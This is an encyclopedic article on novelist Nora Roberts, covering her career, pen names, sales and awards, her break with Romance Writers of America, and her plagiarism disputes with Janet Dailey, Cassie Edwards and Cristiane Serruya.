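# Nora Roberts: her career as a novelist and her defence of authors' rights

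## A career of more than 225 novels

Nora Roberts is an American novelist, born Eleanor Marie Robertson in Silver Spring, Maryland, in 1950. She writes romances, suspense and fantasy as Nora Roberts, and futuristic police novels as J.D. Robb. Her first book came out in 1981, and more than 225 novels have followed. She has also publicly fought plagiarism since 1997. In 2019 she sued the Brazilian writer Cristiane Serruya over copied passages, and in 2023 she condemned the use of authors' books to train AI without permission or pay.

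Roberts's sales give her a far larger audience than many writers who hold similar views, and they also pay for lawyers. In a New Yorker profile excerpted in Beattie's Book Blog's *Real Romance in The New Yorker* (2009), Lauren Collins cited a 2004 Forbes estimate that Roberts grossed $60 million a year, more than John Grisham or Stephen King. In her 2019 blog post *To Sum Up*, Roberts rejected the criticism that her wealth keeps her from knowing what the trade is like for a beginner, and pointed to her own start: "I had a drawer full of rejections."

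### Category romance and the one American writer

Those rejections came from the category romance market. A category romance is a short romance novel that a publisher issues in a numbered line. Shops kept each title until it sold out or the next month's batch arrived. The books are roughly 55,000 words, or 175 to 200 pages, and each line has its own conventions. In the Silhouette Romance line, for instance, authors could describe sexual tension freely but sex only within marriage.

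Harlequin, a Canadian company, was the leading publisher of these books in North America at the end of the 1970s. It bought mostly from British authors and favoured settings in the Commonwealth. In 1975 it had taken on several novels by Janet Dailey, an American who wrote about Americans in the United States, but it was unwilling to risk more books of that kind.

Roberts started writing in February 1979, when, according to Publishers Weekly's *Nora Roberts* (1998), a snowstorm kept her indoors with two small sons. She soon had six manuscripts and sent her work to Harlequin, which turned it down. In her favourite rejection, Harlequin praised the story but explained that it already had its American writer. That writer was Dailey, who admitted in 1997 to copying from Roberts's novels.

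In 1980, Simon & Schuster founded Silhouette Books to publish the American writers Harlequin was rejecting. Nancy Jackson, an editor there, found Roberts's seventh manuscript, *Irish Thoroughbred*, among the unsolicited submissions and offered her a contract. The novel appeared in 1981 as number 81 in the Silhouette Romance line. Roberts used a shortened form of her own name because she assumed that all romance writers had pen names.

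The plot is conventional for its time. A penniless young Irishwoman comes to work on an American horse farm, marries its rich owner to ease her sick uncle's mind, runs away and then reconciles with him. The heroine's temper and independence were less usual. Although category romances were printed as nearly disposable books, their text could keep earning money for decades. Silhouette had planned to sell this one for a month, but it went through five printings by 1984, and in 2000 the company paired it with a sequel, *Irish Rose*, in a volume with a first print run of a million copies.

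### From Silhouette to hardcover

Roberts published 23 novels between 1982 and 1984, nearly all of them with Silhouette. The number slightly overstates how fast she wrote, because some of the books were older work. By her own account, she had one drawer for rejection letters and another for rejected manuscripts, which her agent called the "Magic Drawer", and once she had a publisher she could revise and sell those manuscripts. The Longest Chapter's *How romance adds up* (2009), drawing on Collins's profile, notes that she disowned *Promise Me Tomorrow* (1984) for its clichés and unhappy ending. Used copies of the novel were selling for $100 and more.

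Roberts published *Playing the Odds*, the first novel about the MacGregor family, in 1985, and it was an immediate bestseller. Three more MacGregor books followed within the year. Linked novels about one family, and later trilogies, became her usual form, and she liked to publish them in paperback so that readers could go straight on to the next. The critic Barbara Kemp, quoted in the reference entry *Roberts, Nora 1950–*, thought the family series worked because they gave readers "a real sense of belonging and continuity".

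Two years later Roberts began writing single titles for Bantam. A single title is a novel published on its own rather than as part of a monthly line, so it can be longer and stay in the shops. In 1992 she moved to Putnam, which published her in hardcover. *Montana Sky* (March 1996), her fourth hardcover there and her hundredth full-length book, put her on the hardcover bestseller lists. It is about three half-sisters who must live together on a ranch for a year or lose it. She still wrote paperback originals, and told Publishers Weekly, "I am a popular writer and proud of it."

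The two hundredth, *The Witness*, followed in April 2012. St. Martin's Press has published her new novels since 2017.

In 2009 Collins put the total at 182 novels and described a typical year as five new books: two parts of a paperback trilogy, two J.D. Robb novels and a summer hardcover. Recently Roberts has published four a year. In 2026 these were *Stolen in Death* in February, *The Final Target* in May, *Fury in Death* in September and *Birth of the Witch*, which opens a new trilogy, in November. *Facts About Nora*, a page on her J.D. Robb website, lists *Legacy* (May 2021) as number 238. Counting forward from there, *Birth of the Witch* is roughly her 260th book. Totals vary, probably because only some compilers include novellas, but "more than 225" is now a cautious figure.

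### J.D. Robb, Jill March and Sarah Hardesty

Roberts took a second name because Putnam could not publish her books as fast as she wrote them. Jennifer Prokop, in *Nora Roberts*, the notes to an interview for the podcast *Fated Mates*, mentions that Roberts's publisher once called to tell her she was writing too much. Putnam suggested a pseudonym, which would allow more books a year. Roberts had long wanted to write romantic suspense, and her agent, Amy Berkower, persuaded the publisher to use the new name for that. Her first choice, D.J. MacGregor, was already another author's name, so she settled on J.D. Robb, from her sons' initials and a shortened "Roberts".

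*Naked in Death* appeared in July 1995. At first Roberts and her publisher did not acknowledge that she was Robb, because they wanted the books to attract their own readers. She had planned a trilogy, but the In Death series reached 63 novels with *Fury in Death*, and it also includes novellas.

The books follow Eve Dallas, a New York police lieutenant, from 2058 into the 2060s. Each has a crime to solve, while her relationship with Roarke, whom she marries, continues through the series. Her New York has flying cars, illegal cloning, virtual-reality reconstructions of crime scenes, and droids that adapt to people without being conscious. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robb, J D* observes that the future is purely background in some volumes and that romance conventions dominate throughout. But it also credits Robb with surprisingly good control of the details over thirty years, and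 suggests that she may be the best-selling living writer of science fiction.

Roberts used two other pen names for one sale each. In 1981 or 1982 a tabloid-format magazine offered to buy the first story she had ever written, which no book publisher had wanted, and she sold it as Jill March. Later a British publisher bought a book, which she thinks was *Born in Fire*, and insisted that her own name would confuse readers. Roberts argued, "but had no clout", and the book came out in Britain under the name Sarah Hardesty. The publisher put Roberts's name on later editions. She explained this in 2019 because someone had compared her pen names to putting one's name on a ghostwriter's novel. She answered that she had written the books and that the copyright in both cases was in her own name.

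### Working method

Roberts writes without an outline. She starts from an incident, a character or a setting and writes a short first draft of the basic story. Then she goes back to the beginning, adds detail and atmosphere, and develops the characters more closely. She polishes the prose in a third pass and sends the manuscript to Berkower. She works on one novel at a time, but writes the three books of a trilogy in a row to stay with the same characters.

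Roberts produces so much mainly because she writes for about eight hours a day, including on holiday. Five books a year leaves a little over ten weeks for each, which is fast for three drafts. She recalled that in her Silhouette days she could write a 55,000-word romance "fairly quickly", but never in a week. "My only job is to tell the story," she said in a 2001 interview that Writer's Digest's *5 Nora Roberts Quotes About Writing for Writers* revisits.

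### Sales and bestseller lists

Most of the large figures given for Roberts come from her own website or her publishers, and they depend on the date. *Facts About Nora* lists more than 400 million copies of her books in print as of September 2009. Penguin Random House's *Nora Roberts*, which is undated, gives more than 500 million. These figures count copies printed, which may not all have been sold, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also puts her sales at over half a billion by 2025.

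The best-known statistic, that 27 of her books sell every minute, is an average over thirty years. That rate comes to about 426 million copies over the period, close to the 2009 total, so it appears to have been calculated from that total rather than measured directly. The encyclopedia's more recent estimate of over eight million copies a year is about 15 a minute.

Roberts first reached the New York Times bestseller list in 1991 and first entered it at number one in July 1998, with *Rising Tides*. Every new title from 1999 to at least 2014 made the list. By about 2021, *Facts About Nora* credited her with 219 New York Times bestsellers, 48 of them as Robb, with 1,170 weeks on the list and 220 weeks at number one. The 1,170 weeks apparently include some calendar weeks more than once, because Roberts often has several books on the list at the same time (the three novels of her Key trilogy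 shared it for four weeks), though the site likens the total to 22 unbroken years. She was one of two writers on Time magazine's 2007 list of the 100 most influential people.

### Awards and the break with Romance Writers of America

Roberts joined Romance Writers of America (RWA), the US trade association of romance authors, in 1980 and went to its first conference the next year. RWA gave the RITA awards, which romance authors judged. Sources usually give her total as 21 RITAs, but an NZ Herald profile of her at 61 gave 19.

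Some of the confusion comes from a change in the prize's name. According to Romance Wiki's *Romance Writers of America (RWA) Awards*, it was the Golden Medallion until 1989 and the RITA from 1990 to 2019, and the totals for Roberts combine the two. Counted individually, her wins are seven Golden Medallions between 1983 and 1989 and thirteen RITAs between 1991 and 2009, for a total of 20. These include two for *Born in Ice*, which in 1996 won both its category and the prize for best romance of the year, and one for *Public Secrets* (1991), which some lists omit but Romance Wiki's *RWA Hall Of Fame* includes among her qualifying novels.

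Authors now enter the Hall of Fame after winning three times in one category; the older rule required four wins. Roberts was its first member and qualified in three categories: long contemporary romance, romantic suspense and contemporary single title. Reference works date her entry to 1986, although Romance Wiki puts her fourth qualifying win in 1987.

RWA gave her its Lifetime Achievement Award in 1997 and renamed the award after her in 2008. It still carried her name when Publishers Weekly's *Robyn Carr* (2016) profiled the 2016 winner. RWA now calls it the RWA Lifetime Achievement Award.

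Roberts had left Romance Writers of America (RWA) by then. In *MY POV on RWA*, she traced the break to about 2005, when the leadership drafted a definition of romance as a story of one man and one woman. She wrote a letter of protest to the association's magazine. The president at the time emailed her, urging her to keep quiet and warning that lesbians would take over RWA. Roberts replied that if the magazine didn't print the letter as written, she would buy a full-page advertisement and print it there. As she remembers it, the letter ran in the next issue.

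She stayed a member for another decade and resigned after the San Diego conference of July 2016. The board had moved the literacy signing, which her family's foundation sponsored, from the start of the conference week to the end, and the prizes for unpublished writers from the closing banquet to a lunch. The board told her that the event should centre more on readers. She objected that RWA was a professional body for writers, published and unpublished, and that the change pushed the unpublished ones aside. The foundation also withdrew its sponsorship.

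Roberts gave this account during RWA's crisis of December 2019. The board had suspended the novelist Courtney Milan and barred her from leadership for life after she criticised racist content in another member's book. Locus' *RWA Resignations* (2020) reported that the president, other directors and many members resigned, and that the remaining board later resigned too. RWA then retired the RITA awards.

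Roberts published her statement on 29 December, according to the blog Teach Me Tonight. She declined to comment on Milan's case and wrote instead about the long marginalisation of authors of colour and LGBTQ authors that it had exposed. She criticised herself for having missed it: "I could have been a voice, and I wasn't." She also apologised without qualification for anything offensive in her own couple of hundred books, reasoning that good intentions don't help the people hurt.

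### Critical standing

Roberts is one of the romance writers whom critics have credited as individuals, though they have often treated the genre as the product of a formula in which the author matters little. Collins called her "the Raymond Carver of romance" because her characters prefer cold beer on the porch to daiquiris by the pool. Kemp attributed her following to skill and praised her believable characters and well-researched settings.

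Pamela Regis, who wrote the scholarly history *A Natural History of the Romance Novel*, makes the strongest claim for Roberts, calling her a master of the form and pointing to her dialogue, scene construction and pace. Regis's canon of twentieth-century romance writers, which Penn Press reproduces in *Regis on Canonical Romance Writers in The New Yorker*, consists of Georgette Heyer, Mary Stewart, Jayne Ann Krentz, Roberts, and Janet Dailey "before her self-admitted plagiarism".

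## How plagiarism differs from copyright infringement, and the Janet Dailey case

Regis calls what Dailey did plagiarism, which US law does not punish as such. Roberts sued Dailey for copyright infringement in 1997. The two wrongs often occur together, but a writer can commit either one alone.

Plagiarism is presenting another writer's words or work as one's own, even if the law doesn't forbid it. Copyright infringement is copying protected expression without permission or a legal exception, even if the copier credits the source.

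| What someone does | Plagiarism? | Infringement? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a living author's scenes into a novel under her own name | Yes | Yes | She claims words she did not write and had no permission to use |
| Lifts passages without credit from books in the public domain, where no copyright applies | Yes | No | The claim of authorship is just as false, but anyone may copy the text |
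| Sells a pirated copy of a novel under its true author's name | No | Yes | Nobody lies about who wrote it, but the owner never agreed to the copy |
| Reuses a common plot, such as the marriage of convenience in *Irish Thoroughbred* | No | No | Copyright does not cover ideas, and no writer pretends to have invented this one |

### What a US claim requires

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a copyright claimant in the United States must prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from her work. Defendants rarely admit copying, so courts usually infer it from their access to the earlier book and from similarities that chance does not explain. The claimant must also show that the defendant took enough protected expression to matter. Copyright does not protect facts, ideas, stock scenes or very short phrases.

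A copyright owner need not prove that the defendant meant to copy, so copying unconsciously is no defence to the claim itself. The defendant can plead fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission. Courts then weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market.

US copyright law gives novelists no right to be credited for their work, as IPWatchdog, a website on intellectual property law, explains. It grants that right only for visual art such as paintings and sculptures, so a defendant who convinces a US court that she "merely" plagiarised a novel goes unpunished. Brazil grants the right to novelists too, which mattered when Roberts sued Serruya there in 2019.

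### Two novels, read back to back

Bantam published Roberts's *Sweet Revenge* in December 1988 and reissued it in paperback in the spring of 1997. HarperCollins published Dailey's *Notorious* in paperback the same spring. In May, according to CBS News' *Dailey's Return To Romance*, someone read the two novels back to back, noticed similar scenes and posted a note on a romance website.

Dailey's *Notorious* resembles Roberts's *Sweet Revenge* in its wording, but the plots have little in common. *Sweet Revenge* is about a jewel thief, while the heroine of *Notorious* beats a murder charge and has to save the family ranch. The Seattle Times' *Dailey And Roberts* (1997) printed one exchange from each book in which a man asks a woman to talk about a dream. He touches her cheek, she closes her eyes, he offers to listen, and she answers, "I don't need anyone." In Roberts's version he then says,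 "I'm not going away until you talk to me." In Dailey's he says, "I'm not leaving until you tell me about it." No writer could own "I don't need anyone", but genre conventions can hardly explain why the same lines and gestures come in the same order.

At first Roberts was sure the reader had made a mistake, because she knew Dailey and couldn't imagine her plagiarising anyone. In her 2019 blog post *Plagiarism, Then and Now*, Roberts says her son brought a copy of *Notorious* home from the family bookshop. She opened it at the page the reader had cited and recognised her own work, then found more and more as she leafed through. Her agent, Berkower, contacted Dailey's agent and publisher.

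Roberts is the only source for most of the private dealings that followed. By her account, Dailey's side first denied everything, then suggested that an assistant might have done it, then that the copying was unconscious. Roberts was also under pressure to keep the matter quiet and to remove her own writing from the manuscript of *Notorious* herself. She agreed, out of friendship and inexperience. She remembers sitting on her front deck, crossing out line after line and scene after scene, until she realised that it couldn't be done. Berkower then rang to say that Dailey's publisher wanted to reprint the book and Dailey's agent wanted to know whether Roberts could hurry up. Roberts and Berkower refused and insisted that the publisher withdraw it.

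*Laurie's News & Views Issue #28* (Laurie Likes Books, 1997), a romance reviewer's column, supports part of this story by showing that cuts were under discussion by 28 June 1997. It carried a statement from Roberts, who said that several passages were too similar for coincidence and that there had been a request that they be "rewritten or cut from future editions". She did not say who had made the request or who was supposed to make the changes. HarperCollins would say only that it was looking into questions first raised on the internet.

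Both novelists hired lawyers. Dailey's representatives pressed for a telephone call so that she could apologise, and Roberts reluctantly took it. Again, the only account is Roberts's. She recalls that Dailey, in tears, swore she had copied only that one time, and says she found a copied passage in another of Dailey's novels five minutes after hanging up.

### The admission and the settlement

On 29 July 1997, Dailey publicly admitted that *Notorious* and *Aspen Gold* (1991) contained ideas and passages from several of Roberts's novels. Her statement, which the Associated Press reported, appears in The Spokesman-Review's *Things Get Hot And Sweaty In Romance Novel Plagiarism*. She called the copying "essentially random and non-pervasive" and attributed it to a psychological problem she had never suspected. She said it had happened in the early 1990s, when two of her brothers died of cancer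 and her husband had surgery for lung cancer. She had begun treatment, and she apologised to Roberts and to her readers.

Dailey's publicist, Sanford Brokaw, added that the family's 13-year-old dog had died. In the Los Angeles Times article *Sometimes Love Means You DO Have to Say You're Sorry*, Roberts said the dates were wrong, because a forthcoming manuscript of Dailey's also contained copied material. Brokaw confirmed there was a third book and said they were stopping it. His confirmation is the best independent evidence against Dailey's explanation, because it came from her own side and copying in a forthcoming book is difficult to attribute to a bad spell several years earlier.

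Brokaw also announced a settlement that included a payment to Literacy Volunteers of America. "It's not settled," Roberts answered. She planned to read all of Dailey's recent books before accepting any apology. HarperCollins had agreed to stop selling *Notorious*; *Aspen Gold* was already out of print.

The news broke while Roberts was in Florida for the RWA conference where she received her Lifetime Achievement Award. Her publicist, who did not yet work for her in 1997, has called the timing deliberate and cruel. Roberts maintains that both sides had agreed to say nothing publicly until they reached a resolution, and that she kept the agreement and Dailey didn't. But Roberts had given the June statement a month earlier. Whether that broke the agreement depends on when they made it, which she does not mention. The June statement was mild and did not use the word plagiarism.

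Roberts sued Dailey in August 1997 for copyright infringement, as Dailey's Associated Press obituary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2013) confirms. They settled out of court in April 1998 on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on how much Dailey had taken. Roberts donated the money. Locus' *Roberts vs. Plagiarism* (2019) names Literacy Volunteers of America as the recipient, while Roberts herself said the money went to "literacy and writers' organizations". When a reader suggested on a message board in 2001 that Dailey had made a donation, Roberts replied that Dailey "had no choice but to write me a check".

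All About Romance's *A 2001 Update in the Janet Dailey/Nora Roberts Plagiarism Case* (2001) preserves that reply, in which Roberts also gave her fullest account of the extent of the copying. She said it involved 13 of her books over more than seven years, and included several entire scenes in *Notorious*. Dailey's admission only partly confirms this, since it covered two of her own novels and several of Roberts's. Roberts's recollections are not always exact. She has twice said the dispute lasted two years or more, but the settlement came only about eleven months after the reader's post.

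Dailey later told CBS News that she had not consciously known she was plagiarising, and that she had spent a year in therapy. "There's no rational explanation for what is essentially an irrational act," she said. Roberts was unpersuaded. In CBS News' *Nora Roberts Means Romance*, she pointed to copying in many books over years, and said that being in trouble doesn't entitle a person to steal.

Publishers were more forgiving. HarperCollins published a new Dailey novel, *Calder Pride*, about two years after the lawsuit, and the Publishers Weekly review said that her domestic stress "was generally accepted as the cause" of the plagiarism. In 2001 Kensington signed her for four more books.

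### "I was being a bully"

According to Roberts, many people in the romance world took Dailey's side. They called Dailey an icon and told Roberts that she ought to feel flattered, that she was being a bully, and that she should forgive and move on. Roberts names none of them, but a reader on the 2001 message board also remembered fans who had defended Dailey by making digs at Roberts.

Newspapers treated the affair as a joke. The Associated Press story opened with "There is a reason romance novels all seem to read alike." Kincaid (2019), in *Plagiarism in Romantic Fiction*, a student essay published by Duke University, argues that such coverage made the theft look trivial. The coverage also confused sharing a plot, which wrongs nobody, with copying sentences.

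In 2019, another writer revived the complaint, accusing Roberts of publicly disparaging Dailey. The writer argued that copying happens all the time, especially to best-sellers, and that most authors deal with it privately and professionally. Roberts replied that Dailey had gone public first, and that she would "apologize to no one for standing up for my work".

Roberts says she tried to handle the matter privately. Privacy would have spared a colleague who may have been ill, and it would have spared the genre a week of jokes in 1997. But HarperCollins would have reprinted *Notorious* without some passages, and its readers would never have learned why. Copying may be common, but that excuses neither plagiarism nor infringement.

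### Cassie Edwards and the public domain

Dailey's copying was plagiarism, and Roberts claimed it was also copyright infringement, so we can't tell from that case which of the two she minded more. The Cassie Edwards affair is a better test. Edwards had written more than 100 historical romances, most of them about Native Americans, with over 10 million copies in print. In January 2008 the review blog Smart Bitches, Trashy Books began posting passages from her novels beside the texts they matched. Many of the sources were old reference works whose copyright had expired or never existed, but the bloggers also found newer ones, including a magazine article about ferrets.

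Hillel Italie of the Associated Press gave an example of the copying in *Romance fiction icon Nora Roberts says fellow novelist lifted material* (2008). In *The Cheyenne Indians*, George Bird Grinnell wrote that women thought their ceremonial quillwork as creditable as "bravery and success in war among the men". The matching sentence in Edwards's *Savage Longings* ends with the same eight words. Italie dates Grinnell's book to 1928. A US book published that year was still in copyright in 2008 only if someone had renewed the copyright after 28 years, so Edwards may have been legally free to copy even this passage.

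Edwards's publisher Signet, an imprint of Penguin, said she had done nothing wrong. Its statement, reproduced in Smart Bitches, Trashy Books' *Finally heard back from Signet…* (2008), cited fair use and everyone's freedom to use facts, ideas and public-domain material, and added that popular novels almost never have footnotes. For the older sources, this was a sound answer to a charge of infringement, but the bloggers were making a different charge. Sarah Wendell, one of the two who ran the site, left the law aside and objected that Edwards had used at least six sources verbatim without acknowledgement. She thought a note at the back of the book would have been simple enough.

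Edwards told the Associated Press that she hadn't known she was supposed to credit her sources. Her husband said she took only ideas. Even RWA's president, Sherry Lewis, said, "It's not clear-cut to me."

Roberts, who was also a Penguin author, thought Edwards had clearly plagiarised. She had read the side-by-side comparisons, though none of Edwards's novels, and emailed the Associated Press: "By my definition, copying another's work and passing it as your own equals plagiarism." She said she was no lawyer, but to her it didn't look like "fair use, or fair anything". She also complained to Penguin.

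Roberts's definition of plagiarism doesn't depend on copyright. She objected to Edwards's use of "previously published work" without attribution, and made no exception for books that anyone may legally reprint. Since some of the sources were recent, her statement doesn't prove that she would have condemned borrowing only from old books, but nothing in her wording would excuse it. Her remark about fair use is weaker, because fair use is an exception to copyright and so doesn't apply to public-domain texts.

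Roberts does not consider every similarity plagiarism. In the comments on Smart Bitches, Trashy Books, a reader accused the whole romance genre of plagiarism, citing a couple of sentences close to a passage by the Victorian adventure novelist H. Rider Haggard. Roberts disliked the copying but thought there was too little of it to count. She wrote that there would have to be more in the same work: "Chunks—and a pattern ..."

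A commenter on Smart Bitches, Trashy Books' *Nora Roberts Quoted in AP Article regarding Cassie Edwards* (2008) again argued for privacy, calling Roberts a coward for not telephoning Edwards instead of speaking to the press. Roberts replied in the comments that the reporter had approached her after the first story ran. A message then circulated under Edwards's name, complaining that a fellow author had condemned her. Edwards's representative would neither confirm nor deny that Edwards had written it. Roberts took it as genuine and answered in the comments on Smart Bitches, Trashy Books' *Alleged Response from Cassie Edwards Issued via MySpace* (2008) that she had condemned the act of plagiarism, and still did, but had not condemned Edwards.

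Roberts also offered to match readers' donations to a wildlife charity, in honour of the ferrets. The blog's readers gave nearly $3,000 within hours, according to its post *Toward the Light, Always Toward the Light* (2008). Signet reversed its position within days and began reviewing Edwards's books. In April 2008 it stopped publishing her, citing "irreconcilable editorial differences".

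## The lawsuit against Cristiane Serruya and the trade in bulk-produced books

Roberts had commented on the copying of other people's work in the Edwards affair, but in February 2019 readers found her own sentences in the novels of Cristiane Serruya, a self-published romance writer in Rio de Janeiro who had worked as a lawyer for more than twenty years. Roberts sued her that April. She also wrote a series of blog posts arguing that Amazon's way of paying for e-books encouraged this kind of theft, along with several practices that may be legal.

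### How readers and authors exposed the copying

A reader noticed the first copied passages and told Courtney Milan, a full-time novelist and former law professor. On 18 February Milan published a post calling Serruya "a copyright infringer, a plagiarist, and an idiot". According to Plagiarism Today's *The Cristiane Serruya Plagiarism Scandal*, the post set out more than a dozen passages from Milan's *The Duchess War* and Serruya's *Royal Love*. By the next day, as Donaldson (2019) reported on the entertainment site Pajiba, several other novelists' work had turned up in Serruya's books, and someone had traced a pheasant recipe to the magazine *The Field*. Authors and readers shared their finds on Twitter under the hashtag #CopyPasteCris.

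The count of copied books and authors rose for weeks. Within days, Michelle Pillow, one of the copied novelists, had seen a list of 26 authors, two recipes and two articles (Pillow, 2019, *Plagiarism and Hard Working Authors*). Roberts's first post that month put the count at over two dozen authors and about three dozen books. Two of her later, undated posts gave higher figures: *Blowback* listed 51 books by 34 authors, and *Readers are Amazing* listed 86 books by 36. Soon after the lawsuit began, the Authors Guild's *Nora Roberts Takes a Stand Against Digital Plagiarism* cited a further tally by Roberts of 93 books and 41 authors. The last figure Pillow gives, from a blogger called Caffeinated Fae, is at least 95 books and 43 authors, with 12 of the books Pillow's own. Donaldson wrote in April that a blogger had found 51 authors by the end of February, which does not fit the other counts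 and may be a mistake for Roberts's 51 books.

According to Roberts, Serruya first denied everything. On 19 February she tweeted that she was taking down all the books she had produced with a ghostwriter from Fiverr, a website for cheap freelance work, and that the ghostwriter had closed the account. Her Twitter and Facebook pages and her website soon disappeared. On 20 February Milan posted a note, available on Goodreads, in which the editor of *Royal Love* apologised and denied having known about the plagiarism.

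Two ghostwriters then contacted Milan independently. Roberts reports that both said Serruya had sent them a mishmash of scenes and lines and told them to make it work, and that she apparently never paid them. If their account is true, the copying happened before they started. They had a reason to blame Serruya, and Roberts was repeating what Milan had heard, but two separate accounts that agree are harder to dismiss than one. A novelist also found the same phrase in *Royal Love* and another Serruya book, *Perilous Love*. Serruya may have kept a stock of passages for reuse, or a single ghostwriter may have worked on both books.

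### The claim in Rio de Janeiro

In her first post, Roberts had promised to sue if the theft of her work "reaches the bar of infringement", and to support the other authors if it didn't. So she knew that plagiarism might not be enough for a lawsuit. In a New York Times report, which Pulse Uganda republished as *Nora Roberts Sues Brazilian Writer Who She Says Plagiarized Her Work*, she said that many of the other copied writers couldn't pay for a legal fight, but that she did "have the money".

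*Nora Roberts sues Brazilian author for 'multi-plagiarism'* (2019), an Associated Press story published by Lifestyle.INQ, gives the fullest account of the suit. In February 2019 Serruya told Roberts's publicist, Laura Reeth, by email that she would never plagiarise anyone intentionally. She blamed ghostwriters, and "mentors" who had told her "more, more, more, fast, fast, fast". Roberts wrote back demanding that she admit the copying "without excuses" and permanently withdraw every novel in question. Serruya didn't reply, and Roberts filed her claim on 24 April.

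The claim called Serruya's work "a literary patchwork" and alleged an extraordinary amount of verbatim lifting and close paraphrase. It cited six of her novels, including *Royal Love* and *Royal Affair*. The Associated Press named three Roberts novels as sources (*Unfinished Business*, *River's End* and *Whiskey Beach*), while the New York Times counted ten. The three were probably only examples, since the Times took its own example from a fourth novel, *The Liar* (2015), in which a man sees a beautiful woman and reflects that nobody gets to nearly thirty without seeing a few, if only on a movie screen. The hero of *Royal Affair* (2018) has the same thought in almost the same words, except that he is nearly thirty-seven. The descriptions of the woman also differ, with "superlative" in Serruya's version and "one quick wow" in Roberts's.

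Roberts asked for 3,000 times the highest price at which any of the six books had sold. Brazil's 1998 copyright law sets this multiplier for cases where the number of infringing copies is unknown. The New York Times gave the sum as at least $25,000, which implies a top price of a little over $8. The sum was very small for a writer of Roberts's income, and she promised any proceeds to a literacy programme in Brazil.

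Serruya told the Associated Press that she was a "fanatic" of Roberts's work but had not copied it, and that no notice of a lawsuit had reached her. She often used ghostwriters for parts of her books, she said, and "could not guarantee that no part was copied" by them. She was checking the books with software, because in a novel of 120,000 words it was difficult to know how much might have come from Roberts. She also found Roberts's email rude, and objected that she was not "a girl or a donkey". (In Portuguese, a donkey is also a stupid person.)

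In her reply, Serruya denies that she copied anything herself, but not that her books contain copied text. This might help her reputation, but it doesn't explain why she sold books whose origins she couldn't vouch for.

### Moral rights

Moral rights protect an author's personal connection to a work, separately from the right to sell copies. The two main moral rights are attribution, the right to have one's name on the work, and integrity, the right to stop others from mutilating it. Novelists have both rights under Brazilian law and cannot sell or waive them. US law does not give novelists either right.

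IPWatchdog argued that Roberts could not have brought the case under US copyright law, at least in its current form. Serruya had allegedly taken scattered sentences from many books. In one pair of passages, a man loosens a woman's hair until it pools over her shoulders and says he has wanted to do that since he first saw her. Serruya's version omits Roberts's line "It's hair to get lost in" and adds that the hair cascaded down her back. A US court would ask whether such borrowings added up to enough protected expression, whereas a Brazilian court can treat the missing credit as a wrong in itself.

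This probably overstates the difficulty. The passage from *The Liar* is a run of sentences in their original order, which is much better evidence of infringement than a stock gesture with hair. Milan, who knew US law well, had called the copying of her own book infringement from the start. IPWatchdog also mentions the attorney A. M. Blair's suggestion that a 2017 New York ruling might apply, in which a judge found the makers of children's guides to classic novels liable for infringement. But each guide was based on one whole book, so the comparison with scattered sentences is loose.

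A commenter on the IPWatchdog article thought the claim was weak for a different reason, and was willing to bet that Roberts's sentence about hair was just as close to something by an earlier romance novelist. That is a fair point about the single sentence, but it doesn't explain dozens of matches with the same few authors.

### An early injunction and no known judgment

Roberts won an injunction within about a week. Plagiarism Today's *Nora Roberts Sues Cristiane Serruya, Wins Injunction* reported that the 6th Business Court of Rio de Janeiro had barred all print and electronic sales of the books in the suit. Any royalties due to Serruya had to go into an account held by the court. Brazilian courts normally grant such orders when someone threatens to infringe copyright, according to *Direito Autoral V* (2025), a digest of decisions by the country's Superior Court of Justice (STJ). The order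 therefore doesn't show that the judge had accepted Roberts's whole case.

Saulo Daniel Lopez, a lawyer specialising in authors' rights, told the Associated Press in 2019 that a case like this could take five to ten years. He thought the compensation could be high because a world-renowned writer could claim serious moral damage, meaning harm to her feelings and reputation rather than her income. There was a local precedent from 2006, when an appeal court in Rio found it undeniable that plagiarism caused the copied author suffering and sadness (translated into Spanish in Antequera Parilli, 2008).

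No report of a final judgment or settlement has been found in English or Portuguese. In February 2026 Pillow recalled "an international legal battle, US and Brazil", and was grateful that Roberts had the money and lawyers to fight it, but did not mention an outcome. Lopez estimated that a decision could come as late as 2029.

### Payment by the page

Serruya had blamed her "mentors" for the pressure to produce more books faster, but Roberts blamed Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription service, which pays self-published authors by the page read. She wrote that it "incentivizes the fast and more", regardless of whether the book is good or the author's own work.

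The payment rules mostly support her. An author earns money only the first time a subscriber reads a page, so a novel that someone rereads every year earns no more than one read once and forgotten. A new title starts earning again from its first page. A commenter on *Blowback* pointed out one check on bad books, which is that the author earns nothing more from a subscriber who gives up on the book.

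But several of the tricks Roberts listed evade that check. Click farms page through books to imitate readers. Book stuffers pad a file with extra material, and other sellers buy reviews. Donaldson, drawing on the writer David Gaughran's work, described groups who invented romance authors, hired several writers to write each one's books, and packed multiple books into a single file. One of these "authors" offered readers a chance to win a Tiffany bracelet.

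Amazon told the Associated Press that its investigators and automated systems stop "the vast majority of bad actors" before they publish. "Amazon didn't find any of this," Roberts said of Serruya's books, in which readers and other writers had found the copying. Plagiarism Today made the same criticism and added that many of the originals were already in Amazon's e-book database. It conceded that software can only find similar wording, so somebody has to be paid to judge each match. But it said Amazon had little reason to spend the money while it was earning from the sales. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, opened talks with Amazon about scams and plagiarism.

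Serruya is an atypical example of this trade. Goodreads listed 30 works of hers over six or seven years, or four or five a year, which is about the rate at which Roberts was publishing in 2009. Roberts understood that only some of Serruya's books had been in Kindle Unlimited. Plagiarism Today noted that most people who exploit Amazon's system have no ambition to be authors, whereas Serruya had tried to establish a name for herself.

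### The ghostwriting she accepts

Roberts has no objection to ghostwriters, who write texts that appear under someone else's name. She considers ghostwriting celebrity memoirs honest work. She also accepts series such as Nancy Drew, whose publisher hired various writers to work under one invented name. She accepts the novels that continue Robert Parker's series because each cover names the new author. She thinks a novelist who needs help to finish or repair a book should credit the helper, but in *To Sum Up–Sort Of* she left that decision to the two people involved.

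Roberts objected to clients who pay a stranger a couple of hundred dollars for an entire novel and publish it as their own. "The name on that book is a lie," she wrote. Some people defend such clients by saying that they have a good idea but don't know how to write it. She answered that learning to turn an idea into a story is what writing is. She had little sympathy for the ghostwriters either. Some don't know what they are working on, but she thought a professional ought to find out.

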